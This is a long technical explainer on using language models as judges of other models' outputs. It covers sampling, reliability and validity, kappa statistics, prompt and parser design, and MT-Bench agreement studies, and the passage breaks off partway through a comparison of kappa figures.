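# Language models as judges of outputs: reliability, sampling and reproducibility

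## What a language-model judge is and what it means to trust one

A language-model judge is a large language model that an evaluator uses to decide whether a text, usually written by another language model, has some property. For example, an evaluator might use one to check whether an answer is helpful or whether a summary is faithful to its source. Evaluators use judges because many properties they care about depend on what a text means, which a simple program cannot check.

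Suppose a company's customer support bot must never promise a refund that company policy excludes. Air Canada's chatbot broke such a rule in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. The bot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", but the airline's policy page ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply and bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages.

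A string match would not have caught that reply. In the passage the tribunal quotes, "refund" appears once, in the name of a form. A rule that flags every answer containing "refund" would also flag a correct answer, such as "we cannot refund the difference after you have travelled". A rule that looks for "we will refund you" would miss the bot's reply. Longer lists of phrases help a little, but the same offer can be worded in too many ways, and whether it breaks the rule depends on a second text, the policy. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, met the same difficulty when they compared chat assistants on open-ended questions. Most of the questions had no reference answers, a rule-based checker was extremely hard to devise, and standard measures of word overlap did not help. They instead used strong language models as graders, an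 approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge".

Some requirements can be checked without a language-model judge. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents on 120 tasks in banking, insurance and four other regulated fields. It used ordinary code to check requirements such as whether the customer confirmed a form before it was submitted, and a language model to check those that depend on wording, such as the ban on unsupported promises about the outcome. In 466 runs, the agent reached the right business result but failed on procedure. The judge alone rejected 329 of these, the code alone rejected 38, and both rejected the remaining 99. About seven in ten of these failures therefore rest on the language model's verdict alone, so it matters a good deal whether that verdict deserves trust.

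### A function on paper, a random draw in practice

A *judge predicate* is a judge that answers one yes-or-no question about an output. On paper it is a function of three things:

J(x, y, c) → pass or fail

Here x is the input (the customer's question, together with the policy text), y is the output (the bot's answer) and c is the criterion, for example "the answer offers no refund that the policy excludes". *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) defines a judge in nearly the same way, as a function from a question and an answer to 0 or 1, with correctness as the fixed criterion. We make c a separate variable because an answer can pass one criterion and fail another. Air Canada's reply, for example, was courteous and on topic but offered a refund that the policy excluded.

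*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge as a function that a language model implements given an evaluation context, and stresses the prompt and the processing of the raw output as well as the choice of model. "Judge" is therefore best taken to mean the combination of the model, its prompt, its settings and the parser (the code that extracts the verdict from the model's text), so changing any of these produces a different judge.

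Unlike a mathematical function, a language model run in the ordinary way can return different verdicts on the same input, because it samples each verdict from a probability distribution. For a fixed answer and criterion, it returns "pass" with some probability p, which may be 0.999 or 0.6. Someone who runs the judge once sees a verdict but not p.

### Where the draw comes from

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. An operation called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A setting called *temperature*, written T, divides the scores before this happens:

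p_T(i) = exp(a_i / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

In this formula a_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens j in the vocabulary.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words, whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Changing the temperature keeps the words in the same order but changes how much of the probability goes to the first word. Its probability rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10 it falls to 0.27, close to the 0.25 it would have if all four words were equally likely.

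The program that runs the model then chooses a token. *Sampling* means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating for the next position. *Greedy decoding* means always taking the most probable token. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where it would divide by zero, but as T shrinks the probability of the top token approaches 1, so people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero". Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding always produces the same string if the context and the model's probabilities are the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that real judges vary even at temperature zero, so evidently the context or the probabilities sometimes differ between runs.

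The same formula applies to verdicts. *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) writes it with a_i as the logit of verdict i. If "pass" has a logit one unit above that of "fail", a judge at temperature 1 returns "pass" 73% of the time and "fail" 27% of the time. Several tokens can spell one verdict ("Yes", "yes", "YES"), so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes and divides by the total for yes and no together. For a judge that gives marks out of ten, the formula gives a distribution over the ten scores.

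This account is simplest when the judge writes its verdict first. Many judges write out some reasoning before the verdict, so the verdict's logits depend on reasoning that the model has itself sampled. The overall probability of "pass" is then its average probability across all the lines of reasoning the model might have written, weighted by how likely each one is. Li and colleagues argue that temperature cannot change which verdict ranks first, because dividing every logit by the same number preserves their order. That is right for an immediate verdict, but it may not hold after sampled reasoning, because changing the temperature also changes which reasoning the model is likely to write.

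### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

Removing the randomness would not by itself make a judge trustworthy. A judge that returns "pass" for every text would give the same wrong verdict on the Air Canada reply in all of a thousand runs. *Reliability* is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when it repeats a judgement, and *validity* is how closely its verdicts track the property they are meant to measure. The always-pass judge is perfectly reliable but has no validity. Medical statistics makes a similar distinction. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses "validity" for agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" for agreement between raters who have no such standard.

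A judge must be somewhat reliable to be valid. If its verdict on every answer is close to a coin toss, a single verdict carries almost no information about the answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe repeatability as necessary but not sufficient. They give the example of a judge that compares two answers and always prefers the one in position A, which makes it perfectly repeatable. Of the 16 judges they tested for both repeatability and position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder form of this problem, scoring at least 0.95 on repeatability while favouring one position by more than ten percentage points.

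*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits validity into two demands. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the property being judged unchanged, and it should change its verdict when a small edit changes that property. In the refund case, a new greeting should make no difference, while changing "have already travelled" to "have not yet travelled" should. Judges that met the first demand at least 90% of the time scored 0.945 on it and only 0.319 on the second. The always-pass judge would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Most earlier work had checked only the first demand, which a judge can meet by never changing its verdict.

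Agreement among several judges is not reliable evidence of validity either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three language-model judges with three human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For the comprehensiveness of the legal reasoning, the agreement coefficient was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans, where 1 is perfect agreement. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.33 with the average human score. The study concludes that the judges share a pattern that differs from the human one. That seems plausible, but the humans agreed so little that their average score is very noisy, and even an excellent judge would correlate poorly with it.

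The word "reliability" has an older technical meaning that can also mislead. Psychometricians use a coefficient called KR-20 to measure how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it, and some evaluators now compute such coefficients from a judge's verdicts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, did so for Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.72% of the individual verdicts wrong. The coefficient was 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. Because removing the judge's errors barely changed it, the coefficient mostly reflects the answers and the checklists. Zhu advises that any claim about the judge itself be based on correct labels or varied instructions, since repeated samples from one prompt measure only decoding noise.

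### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators usually estimate validity by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people. The obvious statistic is the share of items on which the two agree, and it can flatter a judge badly. If nearly all of the bot's answers are fine, two raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time without either of them having read a word. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

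κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their own pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement equal to chance gives 0.

When a human and a judge agree on 85% of 200 answers, κ depends on how many answers each passes. If each passes half, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If each passes 90%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. The table gives the counts for both cases and for the always-pass judge compared with the human who passes 90%.

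| Case | Both pass | Both fail | Only the human passes | Only the judge passes | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes 50% | 85 | 85 | 15 | 15 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Each passes 90% | 165 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 85% | 0.17 |
| Judge passes everything | 180 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 90% | 0 |

The judge has 85% agreement with the human on both sets of labels, but it catches 85 of the 100 answers that the human failed when the labels are balanced and 5 of 20 when they are lopsided. The always-pass judge catches none and has the highest agreement of the three.

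Kappa's sensitivity to the balance of labels is also a drawback, because kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most cases. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two veterinary examiners who decided whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding from an examination of the left eye. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but both said no to only one of these, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers artificially rebalanced the labels but kept the number of agreements at 53, kappa rose to 0.77. They warn against comparing kappas between studies with different label balances, and suggest reporting agreement on the yes cases and the no cases separately. In the original data those figures were 94% and 22%, which shows that agreement was poor only on the no cases.

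The *CXBench* judge does fairly well by this measure. It matched an expert on 88% of 120 recorded conversations, and the published precision and recall imply a kappa of about 0.69. The expert failed 93 of the 120, so a judge that failed everything would have reached 77.5% agreement. The researchers had used these same conversations to refine the judge, so the result is probably somewhat inflated.

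Kappa measures only the agreement between two sets of labels. It measures reliability when both sets come from runs of the same judge, and validity when one set comes from a judge and the other from a person, provided the person is right about the criterion.

### Two places where sampling enters

The text being judged stays fixed in all these comparisons, but it varies in a full evaluation because the bot (the *system under test*) is usually a language model that samples its own tokens. The system samples an answer, and then the judge samples a verdict on it.

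Suppose someone puts the same refund question to the bot many times, and 80% of its answers respect the policy. The judge passes each of those with probability 0.95 and each bad answer with probability 0.30, so the overall pass rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. A single verdict has a variance of 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148. About 0.080 of this comes from the judge's random variation on a given answer, and 0.068 comes from variation in the quality of the bot's answers. Judging each saved answer many times reduces only the first part. Collecting more verdicts or more answers won't close the gap between 0.82 and the true rate of 0.80. That gap is a failure of validity, and it looks small only because the good answers the judge fails offset most of the bad ones it passes.

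The relative size of the two parts depends on the system. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended questions, ten times each, and had five judges score every answer from 1 to 10. The variance from generating the answer again was 0.27 for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and indistinguishable from zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The leftover variance, which includes the judges' own noise and some other effects, ranged from 0.56 to 1.49. Asking the stronger models for new answers would therefore have told an evaluator very little about why their scores varied.

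Yu and colleagues distinguish running a task again, which produces a new conversation and a new verdict, from re-grading, which sends the saved conversation back to the judge. If the verdict changes after a new run, either the agent or the judge may be responsible, but if it changes when the same judge re-grades a saved conversation, the change came from the judge.

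## Building a judge: from a property to a parsed verdict

Suppose an evaluator wants to check whether the source document supports every claim in a system's summary. To turn this property into a judge, the evaluator has to write a criterion, choose the judge's inputs and the kind of verdict it gives, and extract that verdict from the judge's output.

### Writing the criterion

The word "supported" leaves several cases open. A summary may include a true statement that isn't in the source, include a total that a reader could work out from two figures in the source, or omit the main finding. If the prompt doesn't cover these cases, the judge will still return verdicts on them, and the evaluator won't know which rule it applied. For this property, it seems sensible to fail true statements that are missing from the source, pass direct inferences, and ignore omissions, since the property concerns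 only the claims in the summary.

Deciding whether omissions count as faults can be enough to change which judging method scores best. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared several ways of judging whether a reference text supports an answer, using labels that treated any omission as a fault. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with nine of the original labels, each time because the answer was correct but incomplete. One such answer gave December 6, 1865 as the ratification date of the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered the amendment's passage. The method that came first on the original labels came last on Zhang's labels with all three judge models, though only by a few answers.

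Negative criteria cause a different kind of error. One criterion in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria, requires an answer to ask the user no follow-up questions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an answer to grade that consisted entirely of such questions. The model correctly explained that the answer failed, but it set the field "criteria_met" to true, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". It is safer to word a criterion so that "yes" always means the output is good.

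Examples of good and bad outputs help some judges. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), models graded student essays on five criteria such as organisation and word choice. On one essay task, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human graders was between 0.36 and 0.50, depending on the criterion. It rose to between 0.47 and 0.55 when the prompt included three graded sample essays and some added context. The same additions did not help Llama 3.1 70B, whose correlations stayed the same or fell on every criterion.

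Clearer wording also does not always bring a judge's scores closer to people's. Han and Kim had five judges score news summaries, found the clauses of the grading instructions on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, rewrite only those. Agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. The correlation between the judges' scores and expert ratings barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.49. A model rewriting an ambiguous clause has no information about which reading the experts had in mind, so its rewrite may adopt the wrong one. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

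### What the judge sees

A judge of faithfulness needs the whole source. When Zhang cut the source texts down to roughly their first sentence, accuracy on one dataset fell by 20 to 24 percentage points. The judges still returned verdicts when the source was removed altogether, and on a second dataset they were right 55% to 75% of the time, presumably because they fell back on what they had learned in training. A bug that drops the source from the prompt could go unnoticed because the verdicts would still look reasonable.

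Giving the judge some background can also help. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on questions about research papers, found that its judge did better when the prompt included the paper's title and abstract. When Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge two-turn conversations, it had trouble locating the assistant's earlier reply if they put each turn in a separate prompt, and did much better if they showed it the full conversation.

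### Three forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues describe three forms of judging. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, it receives one answer and gives it a score. *Reference-guided grading* adds a reference solution to the prompt and can be combined with either of the other two.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgements than grading when there are many systems. Comparing every pair of n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements per question, which is 15 for six systems and 435 for thirty, while grading takes only n. Evaluators often double the number of comparisons by showing each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. The verdict is also only relative. One of two summaries can win even if both contain invented claims, so winning does not show that all of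 a summary's claims are supported.

Single-answer grading is cheaper but misses small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expect its scores to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested how often several judges, scoring two responses separately, gave the higher score to the one GPT-4 preferred. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B did so for 50.1% of pairs and InternLM2.5 20B for 16.9%, and many of the remaining pairs were ties. Ties are much less of a problem for a yes-or-no property, since two faithful summaries ought to get the same verdict.

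Reference-guided grading requires someone to produce a reference, and the judge may then penalise good answers that differ from it. In the summary task, the source document can largely serve as the reference. A model summary would be a poor substitute because it may omit claims that the source supports. Single-answer grading, with a yes-or-no verdict and the source in the prompt, is therefore the natural choice here.

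### Solving the problem before judging it

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used ten maths questions to test whether a reference answer helps a judge. GPT-4 compared answers from two weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when it solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference.

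In one of their examples, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One of the two answers GPT-4 was judging gave $295. GPT-4 calculated the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct. When given only the question, it got $280. Evidently the wrong answer in the prompt influenced its arithmetic, which would explain why solving the problem in the same prompt helped less than solving it separately.

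The test was tiny and the model is very outdated, so we can't infer how current judges perform from these rates. More recent evidence suggests that references still help when a question has one right answer. In 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues, adding a reference to pairwise comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, raised agreement with the correct labels from 0.58 to 0.65 for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 0.61 to 0.69 for Gemma 3 27B. On the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, adding a reference slightly lowered agreement for both models.

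The order of reasoning and verdict also matters, because only reasoning that comes before the verdict can influence it. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tried both orders with 30 models. Verdict-first prompts did slightly worse on average, and the difference was larger for small models. Putting the verdict first may also explain the contradictory reply from Claude Haiku 4.5. Han and Kim describe its explanation as coming before the verdict, but the reply they print has the verdict first.

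For the summary judge, useful reasoning would list the claims and quote the passage that supports each one. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested a method that ties verdicts to passages in this way, and its scores agreed better with human scores in most settings across four benchmarks. The method also fixes the interpretation of the criteria in advance and adjusts the scores to the human scale, so the quotations may account for only part of the improvement.

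### Splitting a property into items

Even with good instructions, a single overall verdict is hard for a judge to give. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that a single score hides the reasons behind it and requires a strong judge to weigh everything together. The alternative is to split the property into a *checklist* of yes-or-no items or a *rubric*, a set of criteria with a description of what earns each score. For a summary, the obvious items are its individual claims. "The company opened two factories in Spain in 2024" contains at least three things to check, namely the number of factories, the country and the year.

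The evaluator then needs a rule for combining the item verdicts. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, takes a weighted average:

score = Σ w_i v_i / Σ w_i

Here v_i is the verdict on item i (1 for a pass in the yes-or-no case) and w_i is its weight. With equal weights and yes-or-no verdicts, the score is the share of items passed. A model solves a question if it scores at least 0.5.

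If the property requires every claim in a summary to be supported, the summary should pass only when all its claims pass. Scoring by the share of supported claims would give 0.8 to a summary with four supported claims and one invented claim, even though it lacks the property. However, requiring all claims to pass means that one mistake by the judge can fail the whole summary. If the judge wrongly fails 3% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a fully supported summary with ten claims passes with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. Reporting the share of supported claims as well is useful because a single mistake affects it much less.

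Splitting helps because a failed item shows where the problem is, and different judges have less room to interpret the task differently. When *OpenBioRQ* replaced free-form scores with a fixed checklist for each question, the correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. That is a large gain in consistency, but the benchmark has no comparison with human experts yet.

The main disadvantage is that a list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out. Zhang's experiment showed this using 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers to each question. One answer was an exact copy of the reference. The other was wrong in TruthfulQA, typically a common misconception, and in ASQA it contained only half of what the reference covered. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

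| What the prompt asks the judge to do | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (wrong answers) | Accuracy on ASQA (incomplete answers) | Tokens per ASQA call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | 97.5% | 77.8% | 570 |
| Apply one overall rubric | 97.0% | 85.0% | 493 |
| Split the reference into claims | 98.5% | 97.5% | 631 |
| Split both | 98.0% | 90.0% | 852 |

GPT-4.1 showed a larger gap, recognising 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer did at least as well as the overall rubric for all four judges, and significantly better for two. The property "every claim is supported" ignores omissions, so the TruthfulQA result is the relevant one here, and it slightly favours splitting the summary. An evaluator who also cares about completeness should judge it as a separate property, using a checklist drawn from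 the source.

Zhang's prompts asked for the verdict before the lists of claims, so in many replies the lists probably came too late to affect the verdict. A judge that lists the claims first might gain more from splitting than these figures suggest.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested eight judges with checklists that GPT-4o had written in six different ways. The judges compared 885 pairs of responses and scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each judgement ten times without a checklist and added one only where the verdicts varied. This selective use significantly improved the comparisons in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but did not significantly improve the scores in any. *Judge Anything* (2025), which covers images,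 video and audio as well as text, found that checklists generally helped scores and sometimes harmed comparisons. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because they used very different material and only the first applied checklists selectively, but they don't support a general rule.

In the simplest test, Han and Kim gave judges the same instructions either unchanged or as a list of separate criteria. On three datasets, the list brought the judges no closer to the human ratings. Splitting seems to help when the items match what the property measures, as in Zhang's ASQA result, and list form alone seems to achieve little.

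### Fixing the format and writing the parser

Biskupski and Kleber asked 37 models for verdicts in four formats. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters were reliable when they could put the verdict in double square brackets anywhere in the reply, or in a small JSON object (a standard notation for structured data) with other text around it. They were much less reliable when the reply had to be pure JSON or had to end with the verdict.

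The following prompt for the summary judge uses embedded JSON. The evaluator's program fills in the two placeholders in curly brackets.

```
Decide whether every claim in the summary is supported by the source.

A claim is supported if the source states or directly implies it. A true claim that is missing from the source is not supported. The judge should ignore anything the summary leaves out.

SOURCE BEGINS
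{source}
SOURCE ENDS

SUMMARY BEGINS
{summary}
SUMMARY ENDS

First list each claim in the summary. Next to it, quote the passage of
the source that supports it, or write "no support".
Then give your verdict once, in one of these two forms:
{"verdict": "pass"}   if every claim has support
{"verdict": "fail"}   if any claim has no support
```

The parser, in Python, accepts a reply only if it contains exactly one verdict in the required form:

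```python
import re

PATTERN = re.compile(r'\{\s*"verdict"\s*:\s*"(pass|fail)"\s*\}')

def parse(reply):
    found = PATTERN.findall(reply)
    if len(found) == 1:
        return found.pop()
    return "unparsed"
```

The labels are "pass" and "fail" rather than "supported" and "unsupported" because a parser that searches for the substring "supported" would also find it inside "unsupported". The reasoning stays outside the JSON object because a stray quotation mark or backslash inside a JSON string can make the whole object unreadable. If the model repeats both options or invents a third label, the parser returns "unparsed". Several of Biskupski and Kleber's judges, for example, answered "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar".

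Many providers can also force a reply to fit a given structure, or *schema*. Han and Kim used this feature for 129,770 requests and, after at most one retry, failed to parse only 27 replies. They had to check that it worked, because with one of Google's schema settings, all 20 test replies followed the schema when they sent the requests one by one, but none did when they sent them as a batch. Before the main experiment, they also ran every judge on 30 invented examples, half clearly good and half clearly bad. This small test can catch broken formats and reversed verdicts, including the one from Claude Haiku 4.5.

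### Deciding what an unreadable reply counts as

Without an enforced schema, parse failures can be common, and how the evaluator counts them can determine the result. Li and colleagues compared direct prompts, which ask only for a verdict, with reasoning prompts, which ask for a short explanation and a verdict inside one JSON object. At a temperature of 0.01, Qwen3-Next-80B had no parse failures on MMLU-Pro with direct prompts, but a failure rate of up to 25% with reasoning prompts. On MT-Bench, the highest rate at that temperature was 5%. Gemma 3 27B had no failures on either dataset with the same prompts, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

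Li and colleagues count an unparsed reply as a disagreement with the correct label. By that measure, reasoning lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's agreement in all three forms of judging. The last column shows agreement among parsed replies only, which is each agreement figure divided by the share of replies that parsed.

| Form of judging (Qwen3-Next-80B, MMLU-Pro) | Agreement, direct prompt | Agreement, reasoning prompt | Unparsed, reasoning prompt | Agreement among parsed replies, reasoning prompt |
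|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.58 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.73 |
| Single-answer grading | 0.70 | 0.63 | 17% | 0.76 |
| Reference-guided grading | 0.65 | 0.64 | 11% | 0.72 |

Among the replies that parsed, the reasoning prompt looks better in every row. Part of this gain may not be real, because the unparsed replies may have come from the harder questions. Reasoning does not always help either, since Gemma's agreement in pairwise comparison fell from 0.61 to 0.53 without any parse failures. Still, a better parser might have reversed the conclusion for Qwen.

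Parse failures are rarely spread evenly over the data, so dropping them is risky. Biskupski and Kleber found that most of their 12 best judges formatted about 99% of replies correctly. On a dataset of jailbreak attacks, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, the rate for many of the smaller models fell to between 74% and 85% with the longest prompt. Some judges, notably Llama 3.3 70B, also occasionally refused to assess harmful material. Dropping such replies from a safety evaluation will tend to exclude the most dangerous outputs.

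A common first step is to ask the judge again, as Han and Kim did, and to record how often this was necessary. How to treat the replies that remain unreadable depends on the judge's purpose. If the judge decides whether a summary goes out to customers, an unreadable reply should count as a fail. If it measures how good the summarising system is, "unparsed" should be a third outcome with its own rate. Suppose the judge passes 150 of 200 summaries, fails 30 and gives no readable verdict on 20. The pass rate is 75% if the unparsed replies count as fails, 83% if the evaluator drops them and 85% if they count as passes. Evaluators should choose the rule before they see the results, and reporting the range from 75% to 85% shows how much that choice affects the pass rate.

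## How well judges agree with people: MT-Bench and later tests

The best-known evidence that a language model can stand in for a human judge comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when comparisons that either side called a tie were excluded, and 66% of the time when they were included. Many later studies also exclude ties, so their results are easy to misread.

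### The MT-Bench study

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three weaker open models (Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B). The 15 pairs of models give 1,200 possible comparisons per turn.

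The language-model judges compared all the pairs. The 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, each voted on at least 20 randomly chosen questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. Both the judges and the labellers could declare a tie. The researchers gave each judge every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed.

The MT-Bench study also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. These voters were unpaid members of the public who asked whatever they liked, so their votes were collected under quite different conditions from the MT-Bench judgments.

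The study defines agreement as the probability that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person give the same vote on a randomly chosen question. The table shows the results with and without ties. The MT-Bench rows are for the first turn.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 (64%) |
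| Claude-v1 and experts, MT-Bench | 54% | 85% | 648 of 1,341 (48%) |
| Two experts, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 (66%) |
| GPT-4 and visitors, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 (63%) |
| Claude-v1 and visitors, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 (48%) |

The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people excludes ties, so it is calculated from 859 of 1,343 votes. In the other 484, GPT-4, the person or both declared a tie, and the published figures imply that they agreed on only about a third of these. Excluding ties also raises the agreement expected from random guessing from 33%, with three options, to 50%, with two.

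Excluding ties can also hide large differences between judges. Claude-v1 often changed its preference when the answers swapped places, which turned many of its verdicts into ties. It matched GPT-4's 85% agreement on the votes where it and the expert both picked a winner, but was 12 points behind when ties were counted.

Both ways of counting are valid. Ties provide little information about which of two systems is better over hundreds of questions, so the figure without ties is informative for that comparison as long as the evaluator also knows how often the judge declares a tie. The figure with ties is more relevant to someone relying on individual verdicts, but it is slightly unfair to GPT-4 because some of the disagreement comes from differences in how ties were handled. The voting page asked people to use the tie button sparingly, while GPT-4's prompt had no such instruction and the researchers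 counted its inconsistent verdicts as ties.

### Whether GPT-4 matched the humans

On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with one another, by three points with ties included and four without. On the second turn, the experts agreed with one another slightly more often than with GPT-4 when ties were included (67% against 66%), but less often when they were excluded (82% against 85%). The sampling error on these differences would be about two points even if every vote were independent, so the results are consistent with GPT-4 agreeing with experts as often as a typical expert does.

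Matching a typical expert is a lower standard than siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. On the first turn, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual experts 81% of the time with ties and 90% without, easily beating the human figure. GPT-4 was some way below this, at 66% and 85%, though no real judge could be expected to reach it, because the majority among a few voters is partly luck.

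When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. Experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right, because the experts saw a fluent argument only for GPT-4's choice.

The averages also depend on which models are compared. Excluding ties, agreement between GPT-4 and the experts ranged from 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. A test set with many easy pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, will raise any competent judge's average. Two versions of the same product usually give closely matched answers, so 70% is probably a better estimate than 85% of how often GPT-4 would have agreed with experts on them.

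### Twenty-one judges on the same data

GPT-4 is long out of date as a judge. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers, from the small Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 541,000 judgements on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. All the judges used the same comparison prompt at temperature zero. The researchers turned off or limited any built-in reasoning, so the results may understate what the models with that feature can do.

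On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, the judges' verdicts matched the human label between 79% and 85% of the time (*exact match*), while Cohen's kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. The gap between the two measures averaged 39 percentage points. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three possible labels.

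That explanation does not fit the numbers. With chance agreement of one third, an exact match of 0.85 gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

which is far above the reported values. To get a kappa of 0.49 from an exact match of 0.85, chance agreement would have to be about 0.70. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but when two raters use the labels in similar proportions, balance lowers it, as in the earlier example of 200 answers.

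More likely, the two measures cover different comparisons. The paper's appendix describes exact match as excluding ties, following Zheng and colleagues, but it describes kappa as the standard formula and mentions no exclusion. If kappa includes ties, a value of 0.49 corresponds to raw agreement of about 66%, the level GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included.

We can check this with a separate experiment. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran five of the same judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and kept ties as a label, so a tie counted as correct only if the human had also declared one. The best setup agreed with the human label 71% of the time and had a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of about 0.36. The fourth column below uses that value to convert the larger study's kappas into raw agreement.

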